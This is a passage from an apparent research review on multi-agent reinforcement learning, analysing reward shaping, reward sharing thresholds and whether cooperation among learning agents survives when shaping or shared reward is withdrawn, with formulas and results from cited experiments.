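Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so a potential could steer learners toward it. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) looked for a strategy to base such a potential on, considering the 16 strategies that remember only the last round and do not randomise. Three of them are best responses to themselves after every possible last round, including rounds the strategy would never produce. One always defects, and another cooperates until somebody defects. The third, Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Pavlov had by far the highest average reward of the three.

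Two Pavlov players who have been cooperating continue to do so. If one of them defects, it earns 4 instead of 3. Their choices now differ, so both defect in the next round and earn 1. Their choices then match, and both cooperate again. A defection therefore gains T − R at once and loses R − P one round later, so it does not pay if

γ(R − P) ≥ T − R

With these payoffs, γ must be at least 0.5, and Babes and colleagues used 0.9. If T were 5, γ would have to be 1, which fits their remark that cooperation would then need a strategy with two rounds of memory.

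The potential of each state is the return a Pavlov player can expect from it when its partner also plays Pavlov. Leaving aside random exploration, this is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 after a round in which the choices matched, and 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 after one in which they differed. Babes and colleagues used these potentials as starting values in the agent's Q-table instead of adding shaping rewards, relying on the equivalence between the two methods.

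The starting values change the agent's estimates in the first few rounds. If the partner cooperates, the agent's first estimate of the return is 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 for cooperating and 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2 for defecting. If the partner defects, the estimates are 25.2 for cooperating and 28 for defecting. The agent therefore starts out learning as if it were in a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is better if the partner cooperates more than seven-ninths of the time. If the agent's table starts at zero instead, its first estimate is 1 higher for defecting than for cooperating, whatever the partner does.

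The researchers ran each of four strategies against an ordinary Q-learner 1,000 times, for 40,000 rounds per run, and averaged the reward per round over the last 5,000 rounds of each run. They also tested each strategy against a partner that always cooperates. One of the four strategies, tit-for-tat, copies the partner's last choice.

| Strategy | Against a Q-learner: 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Against constant cooperation: median |
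|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Plain Q-learner | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Q-learner with Pavlov starting values | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 3.97 |

Two plain Q-learners usually learned to cooperate a good deal, but they did poorly in at least a quarter of runs. Shaping raised the reward in the bad runs through the starting values it gave the learner. The medians were almost the same with and without shaping, and at the 75th percentile the shaped agent did slightly worse than the plain one.

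This is good evidence that help at the start can have a lasting effect, because the agents kept learning from their individual rewards and received nothing extra. Little of the starting values can have remained by the final rounds. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the initial error shrinks by about 63% every 1,000 rounds in a state that the players return to every round. Starting values for rarely visited states would last longer.

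Even with the help, the agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperates, and it did so as thoroughly as the plain Q-learner.

Babes and colleagues warn that the method seems sensitive to learning rates. In their tests, the partner's learning rate was 0.02, twice the shaped agent's. If the partner learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to the partner's current behaviour and the advantage disappears. They consider this unavoidable for an agent meant both to lead a partner that learns and to adapt to one that doesn't. A designer who can't control how fast the other agents learn should therefore not rely on starting values alone.

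### Switching off shaping that agents have been receiving

If shaping is applied by setting the agents' initial Q-values, there is nothing to switch off later. If it is given as reward, removing it doesn't change the equilibria but can disturb a Q-learner, because each Q-value learned with shaping is lower than the correct value without shaping by the potential Φ(s).

In Devlin and Kudenko's game, the helpful potential was 5 at the start, 10 on the risky branch, 15 after a match and 0 elsewhere. The agents did not discount later rewards, so once they have learned to match, the first agent values the risky branch at 10 − 5 = 5 and the safe one at 9 − 5 = 4, leaving exploration aside. When shaping stops, the agent revises the risky branch's value of 5 towards its estimate for the next state, which is 10 − 10 = 0. With a learning rate of α, the value falls below 4 after about 0.2/α episodes,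 before corrected estimates from later states can reach it, and the agent moves to the safe branch. It returns to the risky one only if it finds through exploration that its partner still matches at least 95% of the time.

The designer can avoid this by adding Φ(s) to every entry for state s when shaping stops. By the equivalence above, the agent then has the same table it would have had if it had started with the higher values and never received shaping. A policy-gradient learner that uses complete returns doesn't need this correction, because shaping lowers all returns from a state by the same amount, which leaves the average update unchanged. A learner with a critic can have the same problem as the Q-learner, which is another reason to retrain the critic first, as Tang and colleagues did in Agar.io.

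Fading shaping out gradually, as designers sometimes do in team games, means changing the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential. According to Bahrpeyma, their extension lets the potential change at every step if the agent receives

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in use at step k. The potential that the agent receives on arriving in a state then equals the one it pays on leaving, so the terms still cancel. To end the shaping, the designer sets all later potentials to zero, and the agent pays back Φₖ(s) in its last shaped step. Multiplying the old shaping reward by a shrinking weight does not work as well within an episode, because the agent repays each bonus at a lower weight than it received it. Lowering the weight only between episodes avoids the problem.

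Methods that update the potential from what the agents learn have weaker guarantees. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for cooperating embodied agents, derives its potential from scores of each agent's contribution, which change during training. It sets the potential to zero in final states and cites the result that changing potentials preserve Nash equilibria. Bahrpeyma cautions that if a potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, stored experience or current policy, the proof applies to a larger process that includes the learner, and does not carry over to the original task. The shaping terms also fail to cancel if an agent relearns from a stored transition using an old potential for the first state and a newer one for the second.

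A neural network may not stay at an equilibrium even when theory guarantees that the equilibrium is preserved. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves every equilibrium, as potential-based shaping does. But when Hao and colleagues multiplied the rewards in their small Cleanup by four and used plain gradient descent, 11 of 20 runs lost cooperation if the critic could change layers it shared with the policy. No run lost cooperation with the other two designs, or with smaller rewards. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found a similar gap for shaping itself in 2025, when adding a constant to the potential improved learning in deep networks although in theory it should make no difference.

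### Learned rewards that keep the ranking of outcomes

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) take a newer approach and replace the original reward altogether. They train a neural network to produce frequent rewards for tasks in which the environment gives feedback only occasionally. The network is trained on pairs of recorded stretches of play to give a higher total reward to the one that earned more from the environment. They prove that best responses and Nash equilibria stay the same if, for each agent, the old and new rewards rank all possible courses of play in the same order when the other agents' policies are fixed.

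The proof makes the strong assumption that the environment has no randomness. When outcomes are uncertain, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, lowering the payoff for hunting together from 3 to 2.1 would preserve the order, and joint hunting and joint foraging would both remain equilibria. But hunting would be the better choice only if the partner hunted more than ten-elevenths of the time, instead of half the time. Joint hunting would have a much smaller basin of attraction, and the equilibrium in which both players randomise would move. Partners that explore create this uncertainty even in an environment without randomness.

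In practice, the network only approximates the correct ranking. Abboud and Gal trained it on stretches of 16 steps, but most experiments gave rewards only every 20 steps, so some stretches contained no reward to compare. They tested the method on groups of 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to reach a series of destinations on a grid without blocking one another. Agents generally learned faster with this method than with unshaped training or shaping based on distance to the destination, especially when there were many agents and rewards were rare, but the method had no advantage when the original rewards were frequent.

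These experiments measure how well agents learn, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when the shaping reward is removed. They do show that a learned reward can fail when agents explore too little. Agents moved back and forth to collect small rewards, and the network then trained on more and more of the same behaviour. Greater exploration reduced the problem. Agents caught in such a loop are not at an equilibrium that the theorem covers, so their behaviour could change as soon as they resumed learning from the original reward.

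## How much shared reward does cooperation need in complex social dilemmas?

A designer does not have to remove a shared reward all at once. Agents can keep part of their own reward and share the rest, and the designer can shrink the shared part until cooperation begins to fail. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this arrangement reward exchange. With n agents that each keep a fraction s, agent i receives

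r′ᵢ = s rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

At s = 1 the agents share nothing, and at s = 1/n they have a team reward. The group's total reward is the same at every s.

### Three quarters of a reward

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, if each player keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, two cooperators still receive 3 each and two defectors 1 each, because they exchange equal amounts. When only one player defects, the defector ends up with 4s and the cooperator with 4(1 − s). Greed, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, is therefore 4s − 3. Fear, the gain from defecting on a defector, is 1 − 4(1 − s), which also equals 4s − 3. Both are zero at s = 3/4.

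The designer can cut the share each player gives away from half of its reward to a quarter, and mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium. If the share falls below a quarter, defection is the better choice whatever the partner does.

The damage may take a long time to appear. For the gradient learners discussed earlier, the advantage of cooperating is now 3 − 4s. At s = 0.8 it is −0.2, compared with −1 when sharing ends completely, so cooperation declines five times more slowly. A player that starts at 99.35% would need about 810/η steps to fall to one half, instead of 162/η. A designer who reduces sharing gradually could pass the threshold and make several more reductions before noticing the decline.

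Willis and colleagues point out that the threshold stays the same if the players repeat the game a known number of times, because nothing they do in the last round can affect later ones. If every round may be followed by another and the partner answers a defection by defecting forever, cooperation needs less sharing. The more the players share, the less likely another round has to be. The minimum probability is (4s − 3)/(4s − 1), which is one third without sharing (s = 1) and 9% at s = 0.8.

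Larger groups generally need more sharing. In a three-player version by Willis and colleagues, defecting earns a player 1, while cooperating gives the other two players 3 between them. Cooperation then requires each player to keep at most 3/5 of its own reward. The same calculation gives 3/(n + 2) for n players, or one third for seven. But if each player's cooperation helps only one particular neighbour, players can keep 3/4 by sharing only with the player who helps them.

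Cooperation can also fail in stages. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes a public goods game in which the first part of each contribution is more productive than the rest. Suppose four players each have a dollar, and the pool multiplies the first 50 cents of each contribution by 3 and the rest by 2. Players give the full dollar when s is below 1/2, 50 cents when s is between 1/2 and 3/4, and nothing when s is above 3/4.

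### Estimating the threshold by training

Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest s at which cooperating is best for every player, whatever the others do. Calculating it requires a payoff for every combination of choices, which nobody can write down for a game like Clean Up. They therefore estimated it for Markov games by training agents at different values of s. They used three games from the Melting Pot suite: Commons Harvest and Clean Up, with seven agents each, and Externality Mushrooms, with five. Each agent had its own neural network, and the researchers ran the procedure with five random seeds.

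During pre-training, agents learned from individual reward alone so that they would start out selfish. Training began with one agent in the game and added more over time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven quickly ate them all. An agent that takes too many apples bears less of the future loss when the group is larger.

The researchers then introduced sharing and lowered s in nine steps. In the seven-player games, s went from 0.77 to 1/7, with 18 million time steps of training at each value. At s = 0.25, an agent keeps 0.25 of each apple it eats and receives 0.125 of each apple another agent eats, so its own apples count twice as much as another agent's.

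The table shows the mean total reward at the end of training for values of s near the threshold, with standard deviations in brackets. The p-values come from Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference, here the best average. The researchers treated p below 0.1 as evidence that a value of s did worse than the best one.

| Share kept (s) | Value of own apple relative to another agent's | Commons Harvest | p | Clean Up | p |
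|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 (231) | 0.01 | | |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 (45) | best | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | best |
| 0.22 | 1.7 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 1.3 | | | 4,313 (504) | 0.17 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. This difference is tentative because Clean Up would have the same estimate as Commons Harvest with the more common cutoff of 0.05.

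The change was also more gradual in Clean Up, where agents at s = 0.33 already earned 79% of the best total. Agents in Commons Harvest earned 55% at the same value, and the large standard deviations suggest that only some runs had recovered. All five runs had recovered by s = 0.29.

Training time complicates both estimates. Each stage continued from the one before, so agents in the seven-player games had trained with some sharing for 90 million steps by the end of the stage at s = 0.29. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the lower s. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might change the results. "Cooperation" here means doing about as well as the best groups in the experiment, which may not be the best possible. In Commons Harvest, no group of seven matched the total of a single agent harvesting alone.

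One recorded Clean Up group included the full-time cleaner described earlier. If such a group gathered 4,613 apples, the best average in the table, and the other six agents gathered equal amounts, the cleaner would receive 577 at s = 0.25, only slightly less than the 673 each gatherer would receive. If sharing stopped and nobody changed their behaviour, the cleaner would receive nothing and each gatherer 769.

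*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) links specialization in communal work to giving every agent the same degree of reward sharing. The specialists keep doing this work even when the group's membership changes radically.

### A game that did not need sharing

In Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the total reward. A red mushroom gives its eater 1. A green one gives 2, divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, divided among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. The rewards seem to favour selfishness, since an agent gets only 0.4 from eating a green mushroom but 1 from eating a red one.

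However, eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when the others eat the new ones. When the researchers mixed more and less cooperative policies, agents generally earned more with the cooperative ones, and total reward was highest with one defector in the group. The game therefore did not meet their definition of a social dilemma, which requires every additional cooperator to raise the total.

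Agents that trained in a full group from the beginning ate almost only red mushrooms. Those that started alone and gradually gained partners learned to eat more green ones, because a green mushroom is worth more to its eater in a small group. Both kinds of agent learned from individual reward throughout. Cooperation learned with team reward in this game might therefore continue without it, because the agents would have needed help only to discover that cooperating increased their individual reward.

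### Adding sharing and removing it can have different thresholds

The Melting Pot experiment measured how much sharing selfish agents need before they start to cooperate. A designer who withdraws support needs to know how little sharing will keep cooperative agents cooperating. The two-player games show why these amounts can differ. Reward exchange lowers greed and fear by the same amount:

greed′ = greed − (1 − s)(T − S)

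fear′ = fear − (1 − s)(T − S)

Mutual cooperation is stable if greed′ is at most zero, so each player must give away at least greed/(T − S) of its reward. Defectors who meet only defectors have a reason to start cooperating if fear′ is below zero, so they must give away more than fear/(T − S) of their reward. The table applies both conditions to the three standard games and to a second Prisoner's Dilemma, in which greed is 0.5 and fear is 2. In every game, R is 3 and P is 1.

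| Game | T | S | Share given away to keep cooperation stable | Share given away to draw defectors into cooperation | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with more fear | 3.5 | −1 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two amounts are equal only when greed equals fear. The self-interest level depends on the larger one, so it can greatly overstate how much sharing a cooperative group needs. In the Stag Hunt, the level is 1/2, which means full sharing, although cooperation needs no sharing once it is established.

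In the second Prisoner's Dilemma, players who start by defecting must share more than 4/9 of their rewards before cooperating is in their interest. Once they cooperate, the designer can reduce the share to 1/9. Between these values, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable, so the outcome depends on where the players started, which is called hysteresis. If the designer cuts the share below 1/9 and cooperation collapses, raising it back to 1/5 will not restore cooperation.

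Stopping just above the minimum would also be risky. If the players share 25% of their rewards, cooperating is better as long as the partner cooperates more than 58% of the time. If they share 15%, the partner must cooperate more than 88% of the time. Some random exploration could then end cooperation, as in the riskier Stag Hunts.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, calculate how much a player must care about its partner for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, which is closer to the question of withdrawal. They use the logarithms of the payoffs, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to the poorer player. The partner's payoff needs no weight if T ≤ R, as in the Stag Hunt. Otherwise its weight, relative to the player's own, must be at least

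log(T/R) / log(R/S)

With the Chicken payoffs in the table, this is about 0.38, compared with 0.5 for ordinary payoffs. The formula requires positive payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes the formula's result but not the self-interest level.

### What is known about the threshold for removal

The Melting Pot experiment provides some evidence that the starting point matters. A separate test began with agents that had only trained alone in Commons Harvest or Clean Up. These agents learned to cooperate at the estimated self-interest level and, more slowly, at a slightly higher s, where groups that began as selfish had not fully recovered. Agents that begin by cooperating might tolerate even less sharing, but the researchers did not test this.

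In Commons Harvest, cooperation probably needs some sharing to last. When the researchers mixed restrained agents with agents that overharvested, an agent earned more by overharvesting no matter how many of the others showed restraint. For these policies, the limit for removal should therefore lie between s = 0.29 and s = 1. But Guo and colleagues found no such incentive to overharvest among restrained agents in their open-map version. The amount of sharing cooperation needs may therefore depend on the map and the policies the agents have learned.

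A designer could narrow this range without further training. Suppose one agent in a cooperative group of seven switches to overharvesting, which gains it 10 apples and reduces the others' combined harvest by 60. With sharing, the agent gains 10s from its own harvest and loses 60(1 − s)/6 from its share of the others', so it has no reason to switch while s is at most 1/2. This estimate covers only the policies compared.

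Learning agents can show hysteresis when incentives other than shared reward are varied. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In each round, cooperators had a 20% chance of punishing every defector next to them, at a cost to themselves. The researchers raised this cost from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again. Over part of that range, the level of cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost was rising or falling.

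The formulas above help explain this. Greed and fear were both 0.1 before punishment. With a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.5, the expected penalty lowers greed to −0.1 and the expected cost raises fear to 0.2, so punishment turns the game into a Stag Hunt. The Q-learners could also see how many of their neighbours had cooperated, and they learned to cooperate in cooperative neighbourhoods and defect elsewhere.

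*Emergence of cooperation* (2026), a study of learners that respond to reputation, varied the reward for defecting instead. At one intermediate value, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none. At higher values, cooperation never recovered. Removing shared reward also makes defection more tempting, so a group might pass through a similar range in which chance determines whether it cooperates.

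A temporary change can also have a lasting benefit. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) models a population of Q-learners stuck with an inefficient technology. An outside control increases until the old equilibrium disappears, and the share of investment in that technology drops from 69% to 15%. The control then returns to zero, and the population settles on the better technology.

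*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) gets a similar result by changing only how much a player explores. In its coordination game, one player initially chooses the better equilibrium's action 5% of the time, and 99.7% of the time after a temporary increase in exploration.

The size of the change in incentive may also matter. *Cooperation in changing environments* (2013) found that hysteresis on random networks depended strongly on the range over which the incentive varied. The players in its model imitated one another instead of learning from reward, so this is only weak evidence that a group could recover from a small cut in sharing but not from a large one.

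### Experiments that vary sharing

Training schedules usually increase reward sharing over time. In *Megaverse* (2021), a simulator for agents in three-dimensional worlds, the shared part of the reward rose from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps, because a shared reward makes credit assignment harder. Mohamed and colleagues likewise turned on their agents' social preferences only after a warm-up period. No published study appears to start with cooperative agents and reduce sharing step by step, or to fade out a social preference such as inequity aversion. In Agar.io, Tang and colleagues removed all sharing at once, and cooperation lasted through further training. This result does not show how much sharing cooperation needs in games with more greed.

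Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained separate pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts failed. Pairs trained on individual reward earned a combined 0.12 per time step, and pairs that shared equally earned 0.18. In both conditions, one agent did almost all the cleaning in all ten runs. Removing equal sharing from such a pair might reduce cleaning without ending it, since pairs trained on individual reward still had one agent that cleaned. The larger groups studied by Guo and colleagues, by contrast, earned nothing on individual reward.

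The best pairs earned 0.31, and both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. These agents weighted their own return at 0.3 and their partner's at 0.7, and also preferred equal returns. Their preferences so went beyond equal sharing, and the results don't show that a smaller shared reward would have worked as well.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, came closer to testing withdrawal. The amount of reward sharing changed at random between training episodes, and each agent received a noisy reading of it. Baker then froze the policies and tested them with no sharing and no noise. Because the policies took the amount of sharing as an input, removing sharing could change their behaviour directly, unlike in most tests of frozen policies.

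In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, −2, 4 and 0, agents trained on individual reward alone learned to defect, while Baker's agents learned to cooperate with one another. They also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. By the formula above, players who can't respond to past moves would have to give away a third of their rewards for cooperation to be stable. Baker's agents gave away none of their rewards in the test, but a defector could expect them to retaliate.

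With two players, about half of the training episodes had no sharing, so the agents were learning from individual reward all along. The experiment therefore did not test continued learning after sharing ends. It does suggest that cooperation can withstand a good deal of learning from individual reward if agents also learn to reciprocate. A fixed team reward may not teach them to reciprocate. When agents that shared did so almost equally and knew exactly how much they were sharing, reciprocity never emerged.

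Baker also reports informally that, in most of the environments, agents that shared no rewards did better when their input falsely indicated that they were very uncertain about the sharing. Their cooperation may therefore have depended partly on not knowing that the sharing had stopped.

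## What happens in team tasks when shaping ends or rewards become individual?

When shaping ends in a team task, agents lose the extra rewards for useful steps but still share the reward for the result, so none of them can gain at the group's expense. When individual rewards replace the team reward, helping others may earn an agent nothing or even reduce its own reward. Designers routinely end shaping but very rarely replace the team reward. Teamwork that outlasts shaping is therefore weak evidence about whether it would outlast the team reward.

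In the video game Overcooked, two cooks put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), the cooks receive a shared reward of 20 for each soup they serve. Shaping adds 3 for each ingredient put in a pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up a finished soup, or up to 17 per soup. When the shaping stops, both cooks still get more reward by serving more soup.

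Suppose instead that the cook who serves the soup received the whole 20. A cook could then do better by waiting with a plate and taking soup the other had made. In one kitchen that *CooT* (2025) describes, only one cook can reach the plates and the serving counter, so the other would earn nothing whatever it did. These two cases are inferred from the rules of the game, not from experimental results.

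### Fading out shaping in Overcooked

Designers use shaping because agents that act at random hardly ever serve a soup. Shcherbinin and colleagues found that PPO could not learn a kitchen called Forced Coordination within a million steps from the soup reward alone. A common solution is to start with shaping and reduce it steadily to zero. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) gives the formula for the reward at training step t:

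reward = soup reward + α(t) × shaped reward, where α(t) = max(0, 1 − t/H)

H is the step at which shaping ends. Halfway there, each shaped reward counts for half.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used the same kind of schedule. One of their methods trained groups of three agents with one another, and the agents kept learning after the shaping ended.

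| Kitchen | Shaping reached zero (million steps) | Training ended (million steps) | Training without shaping (million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Coordination Ring | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Counter Circuit | 4 | 6 | 2 |

At the end of training, the agents played very well with their training partners. This is good evidence that teamwork can survive the end of shaping while agents keep learning from a team reward. But the researchers did not train a comparison group with permanent shaping, so the results can't show whether ending it made the agents play worse.

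This result is what we would expect from the incentives. The bonuses are not potential-based, because no later penalty cancels them, so they change the task a little. For example, late in an episode a pair can earn 9 in bonuses by filling a pot that won't be ready before time runs out. Once shaping ends, this earns nothing, but the pair can stop doing it without losing any soup. Nearly everything else that earns a bonus is a necessary step in making soup.

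The main risk is that shaping reaches zero before a pair can serve soup reliably, which leaves it almost no reward to learn from. Many algorithms, including those in both studies, also give agents a small incentive to act randomly so that they keep exploring. Without other rewards, this incentive could gradually erode whatever skill the agents have, and PPO's failure in Forced Coordination suggests that they might not recover it. Neither study tested whether this happens.

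The shaping schedule affects how to interpret the 2026 benchmark's results. The paper gives H as 15 million steps in its text but as 60 million, the full length of training, in its list of settings. If H was 15 million, agents trained for another 45 million steps without shaping, but if it was 60 million, shaping lasted until training ended and the agents never had to keep learning without it.

Shaping can also give each agent a reason to do its share. Shcherbinin and colleagues split the soup reward equally between the cooks but gave each cook the shaping rewards for its own steps. If the shaping rewards end, an idle cook receives as much as a working one. Agents trained on a shared reward do sometimes idle. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents from the start beside a competent model of a human player, most of the agents never learned to play well and left their partner to earn the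 reward. The exception was Forced Coordination, where neither cook can earn anything alone. Such an idle agent has no conflict of interest with its partner and would earn more if it learned to help.

Rewards for particular actions can also give agents distinctive habits, and *CooT* uses them this way. It trained some Overcooked partners with rewards of −20, 0 or 10 for picking up onions. In simulated football, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, it combined rewards for passing, shooting, keeping the ball and scoring in 144 ways to produce varied teammates. This shows that such rewards can strongly affect how a team plays, but it doesn't show how the football agents play after the rewards end.

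### Mixing individual and team reward

The best-known case of partial reward sharing is OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in 2019. OpenAI called the weight on the team's reward "team spirit". If this weight is τ, each player receives

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

At τ = 0 the players share nothing, and at τ = 1 they all receive the same reward. The self-interest level is measured by the share of its own reward that a player keeps, which is 60% in a team of five with τ = 0.5.

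OpenAI raised team spirit from 0 to 1 during training, moving from individual to shared rewards, which is the opposite of removing a team reward. Individual rewards made it easier for the players to learn the effects of their own actions early on, and the team reward then taught them to put the team first. This schedule and more recent ones that increase sharing over time show that agents can learn individual skills first and teamwork later, but they do not show that teamwork would last if the order were reversed.

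*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) compared different mixtures of three rewards: an agent's own reward, the average reward of its team and the average reward of the whole population. Each agent's mixture, called its "credo", stayed fixed throughout learning. Populations could earn over 30% more when agents gave some weight to themselves or their team than when they all shared a single reward. The experiment does not test withdrawing a shared reward, because the mixtures never changed, but it suggests that a group might do better after a designer withdraws part of one.

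### One key for two doors

Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a task that clearly separates individual and collective rewards. Two agents on a grid of 16 squares each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn a further 1 if both doors are opened within 150 steps. To earn the collective reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it so the other can pick it up. The second agent gets no signal that the first has dropped the key, so the researchers call this act a "hidden gift".

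Suppose an agent has opened its own door, and let q be the probability that the other agent will open its door if the first one drops the key. If the first agent keeps the key, the second door stays shut. The table shows what the first agent gains by dropping the key, ignoring discounting. The first row includes a bonus of 1 that Malenfant and Richards tried giving agents for dropping the key after use.

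| Rewards in force | Gain from dropping the key |
|---|---|
| Individual, collective and the bonus for dropping | 1 + q |
| Individual and collective | q |
| Individual only | 0 |

Without the bonus, the agent gains less from dropping the key, but it still has a reason to do so as long as its partner might use the key. If the collective reward ends too, the agent gains nothing by dropping the key, but it also loses nothing because it has no further use for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent that helps its partner gives up reward.

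The researchers did not remove the collective reward from agents that had learned to pass on the key, so the effect can only be inferred from the rewards. Frozen agents would keep passing it on. If the agents continued to learn, their individual rewards would not directly push them to change, since dropping the key after opening their own doors would have zero advantage. Random variation in the updates could still make them stop. They could also stop because an agent that drops the key before opening its own door risks losing 0.5, and a network that learns to avoid this may also become less likely to drop the key afterwards.

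They did train separate agents on individual reward alone. These agents never succeeded in opening both doors, and the reward went to whichever agent reached the key first. So agents don't learn to help just because helping carries no penalty. The result does not show whether agents that had learned to help would stop, because these agents had never learned to cooperate. Agents trained on the collective reward alone sometimes opened both doors, but much less often than agents that received both rewards.

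Even with both rewards in place, the agents struggled to learn to share the key. Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms in the basic task, and with every one the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With four of the algorithms, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. When the researchers also gave each agent its own last action as input, plain policy-gradient agents learned to pass on the key, although their success varied widely. A future removal experiment in this task would therefore need a comparison group that keeps the collective reward. Otherwise, researchers could attribute a loss of cooperation to the reward's removal when it would have happened anyway.

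The bonus for dropping the key after use helped agents learn faster, but a penalty for holding on to it seemed to make them avoid the key altogether.

### Sharing reward only with teammates

A designer can also limit a shared reward to part of the population. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided 30 agents into teams of the same size whose members shared their rewards equally. The agents played single rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, 5 or 10. Each agent could see its partner's team.

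With five teams of six, agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. They learned to defect against outsiders when the benefit was 2, but to cooperate with them when it was 5, even though different teams shared no reward. With benefits of 5 and 10, agents earned about as much under every division into teams as they did in a single team of 30.

Radke and colleagues emphasise that agents cooperated even where defection should have earned them more reward. By their calculation, an agent that doesn't know its partner's team does better by cooperating if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), where c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to the partner. With b = 5 and c = 1, this threshold is one third. But the formula assumes that an agent bears the full cost of helping an outsider, whereas in the experiment the whole team shared it. Cooperation then costs the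 team c every time and brings it b whenever the partner is a teammate, so the threshold is c/b, or one fifth. With five teams, the chance of meeting a teammate was exactly one fifth, so an agent that couldn't recognise its partner's team would have had no reason to prefer either choice.

But the agents could recognise teams, so why they helped outsiders still needs explaining. The table shows how one act of cooperation changes an agent's own reward in that round, for a team of six and a benefit of 5. The second column gives the calculated change if the team reward ended.

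| Partner | With the team reward | With individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate | +0.67 | −1 |
| Outsider | −0.17 | −1 |

When a team shares its rewards, an agent that helps an outsider loses only a sixth of a point. This loss is hard to detect because the agent's reward also depends on how five teammates fare in their own games. A higher benefit makes those results vary more, which could explain why agents learned to exploit outsiders when the benefit was 2 but not when it was 5. If the team reward ended, the loss would rise to a full point and be much easier to detect. Cooperating with teammates would also lower an agent's own reward, so agents that kept learning would have a clear reason to defect against everybody.

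Cooperation with outsiders is more surprising in a later experiment by Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*. Each agent had one teammate, whom it met in only 3% of rounds. Cooperating again cost 1 and gave the partner 5. Agents without a teammate learned to defect, but agents with one cooperated widely and earned a high average reward. Noise is a weaker explanation here, because only one other agent's results affect each agent's reward, and helping an outsider costs half a point. The agents also had plenty of experience with outsiders. They may have learned from their teammate that cooperation pays and applied this to everyone, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

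These results show that agents can cooperate with others who share none of their reward, and that a small amount of reward sharing among teammates may be enough to produce this cooperation. They do not show that agents would cooperate without any shared reward, because the team reward stayed on throughout, as the collective reward did in the training of Avalon-M1, and the agents without teammates defected.

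### Why large teams learn less from a shared reward

In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, having one teammate helped a lot, but the benefit shrank as teams grew. In teams of 30, the average reward fell to about 2, which is what agents earn if they cooperate half the time, and the agents showed almost no preference for either action.
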